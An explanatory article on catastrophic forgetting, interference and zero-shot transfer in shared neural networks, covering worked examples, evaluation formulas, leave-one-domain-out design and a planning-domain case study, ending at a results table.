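# One neural network, many domains: testing for catastrophic forgetting and for transfer to an unseen domain

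## What forgetting and transfer mean when one network learns many domains

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training a neural network on one domain makes it much worse at a domain it learned earlier. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A domain is a body of data or tasks with its own distribution. For example, sketches and photographs are different domains, as are two different video games, or chemistry questions and law questions.

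Engineers often want one network to cover many domains. A network that uses a single set of weights for all of them is called a shared model, and it is compared with specialists, which are models of the same design that each trained on only one domain. Anyone who builds a shared model needs to find out whether it keeps its skill in each domain it trained on, and whether training on varied domains lets it work in a domain it has never seen. A network can do well on either of these and badly on the other, though people confuse them because both seem to be about how general the network is.

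### How training on one domain damages another

Most networks learn by gradient descent. After each example or small batch of examples, the algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, with larger steps for weights that affect the error more. The calculation uses only the examples in the current batch.

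The consequences of this can be worked out by hand for a network with two weights. It estimates the price of a bag of fruit as the number of apples times the first weight plus the number of pears times the second. The true prices are 4 per apple and 2 per pear, and both weights start at zero.

Domain A consists of bags with one apple and one pear, priced at 6. Both weights contribute equally to the error, so gradient descent raises them together and stops at 3 and 3. These weights give the right price for every bag in domain A but the wrong price for each fruit. Domain B consists of bags with a single apple, priced at 4. The network predicts 3, and because the pear weight played no part in that prediction, training raises only the apple weight, to 4. The network now prices domain A bags at 7, though it priced them correctly before training on domain B. This happens even though the two domains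 are compatible, since prices of 4 for an apple and 2 for a pear fit both.

Weights of 4 and 2 would have fitted both domains, and gradient descent finds them if the training data mixes the two kinds of bag. This is called joint training, as opposed to sequential training, in which the network trains on one domain after another without going back.

| Training | Apple weight | Pear weight | Apple and pear (true price 6) | One apple (true price 4) | One pear (true price 2) |
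|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A only | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Domain B only | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A, then B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B mixed | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The same thing happens in networks of realistic size. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi stress in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that a network that forgets its first task when trained on two tasks in sequence can learn both when the examples alternate, so a lack of capacity does not explain the forgetting.

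For a simple enough network, the size of the damage has an exact expression, which appears in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026). It applies when the features (the quantities that the final weights multiply) stay fixed and only those weights move. If learning domain B changes the weights by $\Delta$, the forgetting of domain A is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_A\,\Delta,$$

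where $\Sigma_A$ records which features are active in domain A, and in which combinations. The fruit network meets the condition. There $\Delta$ was (1, 0), the price of every A bag moved by 1, and the loss on domain A (half the squared error) rose from 0 to ½, exactly as the formula has it. Suppose instead that the weights had gone from (3, 3) to (4, 2). That is a bigger change, yet the extra 1 for the apple and the missing 1 for the pear cancel in every A bag, and the forgetting is zero. So what matters is the direction of the update. Movement along directions that domain A never uses costs domain A nothing; the trouble is that plain gradient descent on domain B has no information about which directions those are. (In a deep network the features move too, and the formula is no longer exact.)

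### The discovery of the problem

Researchers who modelled memory with neural networks in the 1980s knew that new learning would disturb old learning, but they expected the disturbance to be mild. As van de Ven and colleagues recount, Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers speculated in 1986 that the effects on earlier tasks of the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out.

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed that a neural network can forget what it has learned when it trains on new material. Their network mastered 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) and then trained on the 17 corresponding "twos" facts. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five trials on the twos. After five more trials they were at 1%, and by 15 trials the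 network got none right.

McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people who, in an older experiment, had learned a list pairing nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for example) and then a second list pairing the same syllables with new adjectives. People forgot the first list gradually, and still recalled more than half of it when their learning of the second had levelled off. According to *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), the network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything on the second right. This happened even though an extra input marked which list was in use, so the two lists did not contradict each other. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because of this difference between the network and people.

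Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, independently reached the same conclusion using networks that had to recognise items they had studied. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Further learning did not reliably improve their ability to tell studied items from unstudied ones, and sometimes reduced it.

Two early qualifications have held up. First, a score of zero does not prove that the old knowledge is gone. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured how long a network took to relearn the old material and found that it often did so very quickly, though later work found that some forgetting is more lasting. Second, forgetting depends on what the network already knows. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that in highly structured domains, the catastrophic effect disappeared if the network had first trained on a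 random sample from the domain. Similarly, if the fruit network had already reached weights of 4 and 2, the apple bags would have produced no error, so training on them would not have changed the weights or caused forgetting.

### Stability and plasticity

A network has to change to learn something new, but stay stable enough to remember what it has already learned. This problem is called the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013) dates the name to work from 1980 and gives the example of people learning to recognise a new friend without suddenly forgetting the faces of their family.

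Catastrophic forgetting results from too much plasticity. *The stability-plasticity dilemma* (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013) also discusses the opposite problem, entrenchment, which results from too little. In many older networks, each unit's output passes through an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0 and 1. Gradient descent scales each weight change by the slope of that curve. Once early training has pushed a unit's output close to 0 or 1, the slope is almost zero, so the weights barely change even if the output is now completely wrong. Items learned early then keep an advantage over items learned late.

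Freezing a network's weights would prevent forgetting, and letting them change freely would prevent entrenchment. A less crude option is to make different inputs activate different units, so that they rely on different weights. Because the inputs then share fewer weights, the network forgets less but also generalises less. It stores what it learns about one thing in the weights between the units active for that thing, and McClelland and colleagues point out that this knowledge can carry over to something else only if the two patterns of activity overlap.

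They demonstrated both forgetting and transfer in one small network, which answered questions about plants and animals. After the network had learned about robins, canaries and other living things, they taught it only one new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, with the old material mixed in. It then correctly answered questions about what sparrows have and what they can do, although no training example had covered those questions. In a separate run, they taught the original network repeatedly that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly, with no old material mixed in. It began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as flightless swimmers. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old material, the network learned them much more slowly but forgot hardly any of what it already knew.

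### Forgetting, interference and positive transfer

The penguin run made some answers worse but slightly improved those about fish. The fish answers improved because in that small world a penguin can do everything a fish can. Describing how one domain affects another therefore takes more than one term, and researchers use the existing terms loosely. Older papers use "catastrophic interference" as a synonym for catastrophic forgetting, but it is clearer to keep the two separate.

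A network has forgotten some of domain A if it performs worse on A after training on domain B than it did before, so forgetting can occur only when training has an order. Retention is the share of the earlier skill that survives. A network cannot have forgotten the domain it trained on last, so poor performance there must have another cause, such as entrenchment. Improvement in an earlier domain after later training, as happened for the fish, is usually called backward transfer, and earlier training that makes a later domain easier to learn is called forward transfer. Both terms also assume a sequence. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, uses these definitions.

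Interference is how much worse a jointly trained shared model performs than specialists, and it can occur even when the domains are not learned in sequence. Suppose a second shop sells the same bag of one apple and one pear for 10. The fruit network has no input that distinguishes the shops, so it must give both bags one price, and joint training on equal numbers of each settles on 8. A specialist for either shop would be exactly right. Showing the network more of the old bags cannot help, because joint training already includes all of them. The network needs an input that identifies the shop. Interference can also occur when the domains together hold more than the weights can store. *Stochastic consolidation of lifelong memory*, a paper on models of biological memory, makes the same distinction in different terms. It contrasts deep learning researchers' assumption that the network could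 solve everything if all the data were present at once with an overloaded memory, which loses information even then.

Positive transfer is the opposite result, in which a shared model beats the specialist in the specialist's own domain. Suppose the stall that sells one-apple-one-pear bags sells a bag with two apples and a pear, whose true price is 10. The specialist, with weights of 3 and 3, predicts 9. The shared model, with weights of 4 and 2, predicts 10 because it also learned the price of an apple from the apple-only bags, while domain A's own data determined only the combined price of an apple and a pear. A shared model can show interference in one domain and positive transfer in another, and the two can cancel out in an average over domains.

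Not all of the gap between a sequentially trained model and a jointly trained one is forgetting. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) argue that some of it arises because a network that sees only one domain tends to settle on the simplest features that fit that domain. The network may never form features that would serve both domains, because neither domain alone requires them. They compare this to a jigsaw puzzle, which is easier with all the pieces on the table than with one piece at a time. The fruit table shows the same effect. Even if both specialists are kept with every weight intact, one prices a pear at 3 and the other at 0. Finding the correct price of 2 requires seeing both kinds of bag together.

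### Domains the network has never seen

Zero-shot transfer is a model's performance in a domain from which it had no training examples. For example, the jointly trained fruit network had no training examples of bags with a single pear, but it prices them correctly.

A single success like this could be due to luck or an easy choice of domain. Leave-one-domain-out evaluation guards against this by training on all domains but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until each domain has been left out once. The fruit network passes every round with the three kinds of bag (apple, pear, and one of each), because any two of them determine both weights. We can then add a fourth domain, bags with a single cherry, and give the network a cherry weight that starts at zero. After joint training on all four domains, the network prices every bag perfectly, without interference or forgetting. But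 if cherries are left out of training, the cherry weight stays at zero, so the network predicts a price of zero for a cherry. Its scores on the domains it was trained on would not reveal this failure.

The extreme case is a separate network for each domain, switched on whenever that domain comes up. As van de Ven and colleagues note, this arrangement never forgets. It also has no interference, since the networks share nothing, but it has no network for a new domain. A single large model can come close to this if it learns to recognise each domain and apply rules specific to it, and it will score very well on those domains. A network can also forget and still transfer. The network trained on mixed bags and then on apples has forgotten the mixed bags, yet it prices a bag of two apples, a kind it never saw, at exactly 8.

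Failure in an unseen domain is harder to interpret than failure in a seen one. The network may have missed a pattern in its training domains. Or the new domain may follow a rule that those domains gave no hint of, like the shop that charges 10, in which case no method of training on the old data could have succeeded.

### Why the questions matter in practice

One shared model is cheaper to store and maintain than a collection of specialists. It also removes the need to decide which specialist should handle each input, which is difficult because inputs outside the laboratory seldom come with a domain label. Forgetting reduces these savings. When new data appear after an expensive training run, the cheap option would be to train on the new data alone, but this damages the old skills. According to van de Ven and colleagues, continuing to train on old and new data together often gives disappointing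 results too, and companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals despite the cost. Remedies such as mixing a few old examples into the new training data have drawbacks of their own.

Transfer to unseen domains matters because users apply networks to domains that developers did not collect data from. A network that reads medical scans will be used at a hospital whose scanner was not in the training set, and a game-playing network may be given a game written after its training ended. Developers cannot test on data that do not exist yet, so they leave one of their existing domains out of training and test the network on that.

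## How to design and score the tests

To measure both how much skill a shared model loses by covering several domains and how well it would handle an unseen one, a developer has to train several networks of the same design on different selections of the data. The developer then scores them all on the same test sets, one per domain, and none of the test examples appear in training.

### The networks to train

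1. Train one specialist for each domain. Its score shows what this design can reach there.
2. Train one network jointly on all the domains.
3. Train one network sequentially. After each stage, test it on every domain, including the domains still to come.
4. Do the leave-one-domain-out runs, with a fresh network for each domain left out.
5. Measure the floor in each domain, meaning the score that a system gets without learning the domain.

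Testing *D* domains takes 2*D* + 2 training runs, so three domains take eight. Each run requires choosing settings and when to stop. In a leave-one-domain-out run, those choices must not use data from the held-out domain, or it no longer counts as unseen. In a sequential run, they must follow a rule, fixed beforehand, for weighing performance on earlier domains against performance on the new one.

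Eight runs are a minimum, because luck affects the scores. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine training methods on seven image collections. It repeated the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, because one method can beat another merely through a luckier search for settings. In total, it trained 45,900 networks.

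Chance is often too low a baseline. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the state of a planning problem after an action by ranking 128 candidate states. They counted a prediction as correct if the true state ranked in the top five, so guessing scores 3.9%. Yet a rule that always predicts "nothing changed" scored 73.7% in their easiest setting, where the wrong candidates came from across the domain. Comparing a trained network only with chance would therefore greatly overstate what it had learned.

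The floor also helps catch mistakes. If a developer shuffles the training labels, leaving nothing to learn, and reruns everything, the score should drop to chance. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a constructed example with random labels in which a classifier still reached 93.3% accuracy, because the analyst had picked the input features using the whole data set, including the test examples. Picking them from the training examples alone lowered the accuracy to 51.7%.

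### The formulas

The scores for the sequential run come from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They collect the test results in a matrix $R$, in which $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on domain $j$ after training stage $i$. With $D$ domains and a floor of $b_j$ in domain $j$ (they use the accuracy of the network at its random starting weights), the scores are:

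$$\text{average final accuracy} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} R_{D,j}$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{j=1}^{D-1}\left(R_{D,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{j=2}^{D}\left(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\right)$$

Backward transfer compares the accuracy in a domain after all training with the accuracy just after the network trained on that domain. It excludes the last domain, because no training follows it. Forward transfer compares the accuracy in a domain just before the network trains on it with the floor. It excludes the first domain.

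The other runs need two more scores. Let $S_j$ be the specialist's accuracy in domain $j$, $J_j$ the joint network's, and $L_j$ the accuracy of the network that trained on every domain except $j$. Then

$$\text{interference gap}_j = S_j - J_j \qquad\qquad \text{share recovered}_j = \frac{L_j-b_j}{S_j-b_j}$$

The share recovered is the fraction of the gap between the floor and the specialist that a network closes without any training examples from the domain. It is 0% for a network that does no better than the floor and 100% for one that matches the specialist.

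### A worked example

This table shows invented accuracies, in percent, on domains A, B and C. The sequential network trains on the domains in that order.

| Network | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, after A | 90 | 20 | 30 |
| Sequential, after A and B | 70 | 85 | 35 |
| Sequential, after A, B and C | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Specialists | 90 | 88 | 82 |
| Joint | 86 | 84 | 80 |
| Trained on the other two domains | 45 | 30 | 40 |
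| Floor | 22 | 22 | 22 |

The first three rows of numbers are the matrix $R$. The scores follow:

- Average final accuracy: (60 + 75 + 80) / 3 = 71.7. The same average for the joint network is 83.3.
- Backward transfer: ((60 − 90) + (75 − 85)) / 2 = −20.
- Forward transfer: ((20 − 22) + (35 − 22)) / 2 = +5.5.
- Mean interference gap: (4 + 4 + 2) / 3 = 3.3.
- Share recovered: 23/68 = 34% in A, 8/66 = 12% in B, 18/60 = 30% in C.

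Backward transfer measures forgetting. The network lost 30 points in A and 10 in B after learning them, and it had more time to forget A. The specialists average 86.7, 15 points more than the sequential network's final average. Forgetting explains 13.3 of those points (40 lost points spread over three domains). The other 1.7 points come from mild entrenchment, a failure to learn the later domains as well as the specialists did. The network reached only 85 in B and 80 in C when it trained on them, while the specialists reached 88 and 82.

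The joint network trained on the same data as the sequential one and scores 11.7 points higher on average. The same design can therefore learn all three domains, with a loss of 3.3 points to interference. A developer who wants to improve the sequential network should look at the order in which it sees the data before trying a larger network.

The forward transfer score of +5.5 is an average of two results. Training on A did not help with B (−2), but training on A and B helped with C (+13). The leave-one-domain-out network for C also trained only on A and B, so it gives a second measurement of how much they help with C. It scored 40 on C, compared with 35 for the sequential network. By that stage the sequential network had already lost 20 points on A, so it probably had less to carry over.

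The share recovered measures transfer to an unseen domain. It is the fraction of the gap between the floor and the specialist that a network closes without having seen the domain. Here it is only 12% to 34%, and the result for B is close to no transfer, although the joint network comes within 4 points of the specialist on every domain.

### What the averages hide

A backward transfer of zero is no achievement if the network learned little in the first place. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own experiments include such a case. They made 20 domains out of handwritten digits by rotating the images through a different fixed angle for each domain. One network that trained on the angles in sequence, with a single pass through the data, ended at 53% average accuracy with a backward transfer of −8 points. With five passes it ended at 43%, and backward transfer was −40. The same network trained on shuffled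 data reached 83% with one pass and 89% with five, so extra training helped the joint network and hurt the sequential one. They also trained 20 separate small networks, one per angle. These forgot nothing, but reached only 56% to 67%. (Each had a twentieth of the shared network's hidden units, so they are not specialists in the sense used here. Comparing the joint network with specialists that small would make interference look like positive transfer.)

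Sequential scores also depend on the order of the domains. If the network in the worked example had trained on C first, it would have had the most time to forget C. A developer with three domains can run all six orders. Ten domains have more than three million possible orders, so a small random sample has to be enough.

The interference gap is a net figure, so it can hide gains and losses that offset each other. Zhang, Hayes and Kanan, in *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning*, therefore compare the joint network with the specialist example by example. Their interference score is the fraction of the specialist's correct answers that the joint network gets wrong. Their transfer score is the fraction of the specialist's wrong answers that the joint network gets right. Suppose the specialist gets 90 of 100 test examples from domain A right and the joint network gets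 86. The joint network might have lost 4 of the 90 and gained none of the other 10, for an interference score of 4.4% and a transfer score of 0%. Or it might have lost 10 and gained 6, for scores of 11.1% and 60%. The gap is 4 points in both cases, but joint training affected many more answers in the second.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on pairs of image collections and checked whether a domain that helped as pretraining also helped in joint training. When they measured the benefit by net gain in accuracy, the correlation between pretraining and joint training ranged from 0.03 to 0.74, depending on network size. When they used the transfer score, it was at least 0.98 at every size. They conclude that the example-by-example scores are more robust. That may be right, but two specialists that start from different random weights will also disagree about some examples,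 so neither of those scores would be zero even if the second domain had no effect. Some of the high correlation could come from examples that are easy or hard for any network. Training a second specialist on the same domain and scoring it against the first would provide the missing baseline.

### What to hold out

Several tests use "unseen" data, but they differ in how much related data the network has already been trained on. A leave-one-domain-out run is the most demanding of them.

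| Held out | Still in the training data | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Single examples | Other examples from the same problems | The network can fill gaps in familiar material |
| Whole problems | Other problems from the same domain | It can handle new problems in a familiar domain |
| A combination, such as legal text in Czech | Legal text in other languages, and other text in Czech | It can combine things it learned separately |
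| A whole domain | Other domains only | It can transfer to an unseen domain |

Shlomi and colleagues test at three of these levels. Two of their settings hold out single steps or plans from planning problems that the network has trained on, two hold out whole problems, and two hold out whole domains. For medical data, *Model validation in machine learning* similarly recommends repeating the evaluation one level up, with new patients instead of new images, or new hospitals instead of new patients. If performance drops markedly, the original test was too easy to support the claim.

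Vu, Khadivi and colleagues (2022) held out combinations of language and domain when training a shared translation network in *Can Domains Be Transferred Across Languages in Multi-Domain Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?* They had translated text in five domains (law, IT, the Koran, medicine and subtitles) for every pair among English, French and German, and for English paired with Czech and with Polish. In each run they removed one domain from only the Czech and Polish pairs. With law removed, the network still trained on legal text in English, French and German, and on Czech and Polish text in the other four domains. They call this leave-one-domain-out, although the network trained on every domain and lacked only certain combinations.

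The translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The results show both interference and transfer. For the English, French and German pairs, a network trained on a single domain scored 41.4 in that domain, while the shared network scored 37.3. For the Czech and Polish pairs, which had no data in that domain, the shared network scored 21.7 and the single-domain network 6.8, because the shared network had trained on those pairs in other domains. Knowledge of a domain also transferred somewhat between languages. From English into Czech in the missing domain, a network trained only on English and Czech scored 12.4, and a comparable network trained on all the languages scored 14.5.

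The missing data hurt far more when the network had to write the language than when it had to read it. In one of Vu and colleagues' best versions, the shared network scored 29.1 BLEU when it translated from Czech or Polish into English in the missing domain, but 14.3 in the other direction. BLEU scores for different target languages are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that reading legal Czech was much easier than writing it. For pairs with no training data at all, such as German to Czech, the basic shared network often wrote in the wrong language, and produced Czech in only 33% of the cases where it should have. Vu and colleagues raised this to 65% by also training the network to recognise the domain of its input. Some of the apparent improvement in transfer between domains for those pairs therefore comes from writing in the right language.

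Test data can leak into training even when a whole domain is held out. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the usual rotated-digits test makes every domain from the same 1,000 images of digits, so a network can be trained on a handwritten 7 at one angle and tested on the same 7 at another. They divided the original images among the domains so that each was used in only one.

### Domains that pretraining has already covered

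Most large networks today start from weights pretrained on an enormous general dataset, often scraped from the web, and the leave-one-domain-out run trains them further. The developer controls the data used in that run but may know very little about the pretraining data.

CLIP, a network that learns to match images with captions, illustrates the problem. It did much better on sketches and paintings than older networks trained mostly on photographs, and many researchers took this as evidence of transfer. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of the test images from CLIP's training data and found that it still did well. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that separates natural images from renditions, such as sketches, paintings and clip art. They found that at least 6.4% of the cleaned data, or about 12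 million images, were renditions. When they filtered the collection down to 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on those, it did noticeably worse on renditions.

Testing on data newer than the model doesn't ensure that the domain is new to it. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) scored 13 methods for forecasting time series on observations from 2026, after the release of every pretrained model in the comparison, so no model could have memorised the answers. The largest advantage for pretrained models still came on Wikipedia page views, and one family of models, TimesFM, had been pretrained mostly on older Wikipedia page views. To check whether Wikipedia traffic simply suits pretrained models in general, Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared TimesFM with another pretrained family, Chronos, on identical series. TimesFM outranked Chronos by 0.53 places on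 Wikipedia and by 0.09 places elsewhere. They describe the effect as modest and as an association, which seems fair because it rests on one well-documented training collection.

There are several ways to deal with this. Zhang and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, which avoids the problem but is practical only for small networks. Filtering the pretraining data, as was possible for CLIP, requires access to the data and the money to retrain. A cheaper option is to sort the test examples. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) separates examples that the pretrained network already matched well with their correct labels from those it did not. On five standard image collections, every method, including those with the best overall scores, did poorly on the badly matched examples.

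At the very least, a developer can test the pretrained network on the left-out domain before any further training and use that score as the floor. Suppose the pretrained network in the worked example had already scored 40 in domain A. The leave-one-domain-out network's score of 45 would then recover 5 of a possible 50 points, or 10% instead of 34%. Most of the gain previously attributed to training on the other domains would be attributed to pretraining.

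### Few domains, wide uncertainty

A test with 3,000 questions looks precise. But if the claim is about transfer to new domains, the relevant sample is the domains, and there may be only three. Questions from one domain tend to go right or wrong together, so each extra question adds less information than it seems to. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a correction for questions that come in groups. For a large test it comes to

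$$\text{clustered standard error}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}E_g^{2}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $E_g$ is the sum of the differences between each score in group $g$ and the mean score of the whole test. If the questions in a group are unrelated, the positive and negative differences largely cancel. If the model always gets the questions in a group all right or all wrong, each group counts as a single observation. Miller applied the formula to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, which raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

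The formula works well for hundreds of groups and badly for three, but simple arithmetic shows how the uncertainty behaves. If the true left-out score varies between domains with variance $\sigma_d^2$, and single questions add variance $\sigma_q^2$, then the mean over $D$ domains with $n$ questions each has variance

$$\frac{\sigma_d^2}{D}+\frac{\sigma_q^2}{Dn}.$$

Adding questions per domain shrinks only the second term. If left-out accuracy varies between domains with a standard deviation of 8 points, about the same as in the worked example, then three domains of 1,000 questions each give a standard error of the mean of 4.7 points. Increasing to 10,000 questions per domain reduces it only to 4.6, while spreading the original 3,000 questions over twelve domains reduces it to 2.5.

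Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, reach a similar conclusion about leaderboards for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They estimate reliability, the share of variation in measured scores that reflects differences between models that would persist on new benchmarks, tasks and supporting software. For a ranking meant to hold across diverse tasks, they project that reliability rises from 0.44 to 0.75 if the same number of tasks comes from nine benchmarks instead of one. They also prove that adding tasks cannot remove the error that comes from having few benchmarks.

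The worked example has a mean share recovered of 25%. A standard 95% interval, with the three domains as the sample, runs from −4% to 54%, so the data are compatible with no transfer. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the three results as independent, while leave-one-domain-out networks share much of their training data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain why such overlap makes the usual estimate of variance too small. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured how well such intervals work in ordinary cross-validation, in which random fifths of the data take turns as the test set. Across more than 1,800 data sets, 95% intervals contained the true score 55% of the time. A correction for the small number of parts raised this to 70%.

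### Unequal data and unequal tests

If domain A supplies 90% of the data in a joint run, the network may do worse than the specialist in C because it rarely saw C, and the gap would look like a conflict between domains. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by giving every domain the same number of classes and training images. In leave-one-domain-out runs, leaving out the largest domain also removes most of the training data, so the score for that domain reflects a smaller training set as well as an unfamiliar domain. Cutting all domains to the same size fixes both problems but discards data.

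Domain size also affects the average score. Suppose that in the worked example A had 8,000 test questions, and B and C had 1,000 each. The average left-out accuracy would be 43% over all questions, which would mostly reflect A, and 38.3% if each domain counted equally. Equal weighting makes more sense for a claim about new domains. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a study of how language models choose software tools, leaves out each of its 49 domains in turn and weights them equally, however many tasks each has. It excludes domains with too few candidate tools for a meaningful test, and applies the same exclusions to every method it compares. An equally weighted average can still hide a domain where the network fails, so the individual scores belong in the results too.

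Raw scores from different domains are hard to compare because some test sets are easier than others. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) studies networks that detect facial movements in video, and leaves out one data set at a time. A raised upper lip appears in 59% of the labelled material in one data set and 1% in another, so a rule that always gives the more common answer is right 59% of the time in the first and 99% in the second. The test procedure matters just as much. When Shlomi and colleagues enlarged the list of candidate states in one planning domain from 128 to all 46,205, the same network ranked the true state first 35.2% of the time, down from 99.0%.

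The share recovered corrects for much of this, since it measures each domain against its own floor and its own specialist. But it becomes useless when the floor and the specialist are close. With a floor of 22 and a specialist at 25, one point of noise moves the share by 33 percentage points. This happens in some domains, such as daily exchange rates, where Moghadasi and Ghaderi could not distinguish any of the 13 methods from a rule that repeats past values. For such a domain, it is better to report that there was nothing to recover than to give a percentage.

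### Where one domain ends and the next begins

All of these scores depend on a list of domains that someone has to draw up. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted about 200 million web images into natural images and renditions, and 25% fit neither class at ordinary thresholds. These included collages and photographs with large drawn elements. The unclassified share was 64% at the strict thresholds they needed for clean training data.

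How researchers group the domains changes how hard the test is. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat sketches, paintings, clip art and quick drawings as one domain, while other studies count them as four. If sketches are a separate domain, leaving them out of training still leaves clip art and quick drawings in, so a network may do well on sketches without having learned much that would help with, say, infrared photographs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi similarly had to decide how to group daily, weekly and monthly page views, and counted them as one domain. A developer who is unsure can run the test twice, first leaving out the single domain and then the whole family of similar ones. If the score falls sharply in the second run, the first score depended mostly on the similar domains in the training data.

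*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that adding domains to a benchmark widens its coverage but doesn't by itself show that the results extend beyond those domains. Showing that would require the tested domains to resemble future ones, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. Moghadasi and Ghaderi note that every domain in their study consists of data that somebody chose to publish continuously and openly. Such data are the easiest to build a test from and the most likely to have been in the pretraining collection.

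## Predicting the effects of actions in nine planning domains

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal, and a planning program needs some way to predict what each action will do. Shlomi and colleagues built a small network, EmbedPlan, to make these predictions. They tested it as a single model shared across nine planning domains, and also on domains left out of its training. Planning suits these tests because every domain has an exact simulator, so the right answer is always known.

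The nine domains come from the benchmark *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2024). In Ferry, a boat carries cars one at a time, and in Logistics, trucks and airplanes deliver packages. In Blocksworld, a robot arm stacks blocks, and Depot combines trucks with hoists that stack crates. Robots paint a tiled floor in Floortile, clear rock to reach gold in Goldminer, and carry keys through a grid of locked cells in Grid. In Rovers and Satellite, machines collect samples and take images.

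A domain defines the kinds of action available, and each problem within it defines the objects, the starting state and the goal. In one Ferry example, the ferry is at location l0 carrying car c1, car c0 is also at l0, and car c2 is at l1. The action unloads c1 at l0, so in the correct next state c1 is at l0, the ferry is empty, and nothing else has changed. Shlomi and colleagues extracted 2.97 million such steps from 67 problems and used templates to turn the facts in each state into English.

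### How EmbedPlan predicts the next state

EmbedPlan uses a language model only to turn text into an embedding, a single list of numbers that summarises the text. The main results use Llama-3.3-70B, which has 70 billion weights and produces embeddings of 8,192 numbers. Its weights are frozen, meaning they never change, so each state needs embedding only once. After that, a prediction takes about 0.17 milliseconds. When Shlomi and colleagues had a language model write out the next state instead, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, it took about 1.9 seconds per step.

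All the learning happens in a much smaller network called the head. It shrinks the embeddings of the state and the action to 128 numbers each and combines them into a predicted embedding of the next state:

$$\hat h = T\big(\pi_s(E(s)),\ \pi_a(E(a))\big)$$

Here $E$ is the frozen language model, $s$ is the state and $a$ is the action. In the head, $\pi_s$ and $\pi_a$ shrink the embeddings and $T$ makes the prediction. A shortcut feeds the current state into $T$'s output, so $T$ mainly has to learn what the action changes.

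To turn the predicted embedding into a state, EmbedPlan ranks 128 candidate states, one of which is correct, by the cosine similarity between their shrunken embeddings and the predicted one. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. Hit@5 is the percentage of test steps for which the correct state ranks in the top five. Guessing gives 3.9%, and a head with random weights scored 4.2%.

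The head trains on batches of 128 steps. For step $i$, it pays the penalty

$$-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat h_i,h_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{128}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(\hat h_i,h_j)/\tau)}$$

where $h_j$ is the shrunken embedding of the true next state in step $j$, sim is cosine similarity, and $\tau$ is a constant set to 0.07. The penalty is small when a prediction is close to its own next state and far from the other 127. A second penalty, with twice the weight, compares the true action with up to 50 other actions applied to the same state. It is small when the true action gives the prediction closest to the true next state. Without the second penalty, specialists scored 35.3% on unseen problems instead of 54.6%.

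### Six tests of increasing difficulty

| Trained on | Tested on | Source of the 127 wrong candidates | Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the steps in a domain | The other 20% | The whole domain | 99.7% |
| Some optimal plans for a problem | Other optimal plans for the same problem | Next states in alternative plans | 51.2% |
| About 80% of the problems in a domain | The other problems | The same problem | 54.6% |
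| About 80% of the problems in all nine domains | The other problems | The same problem | 37.2% |
| Eight domains | The ninth | The whole ninth domain | 9.2% |
| One domain | A different domain | The whole tested domain | 6.6% |

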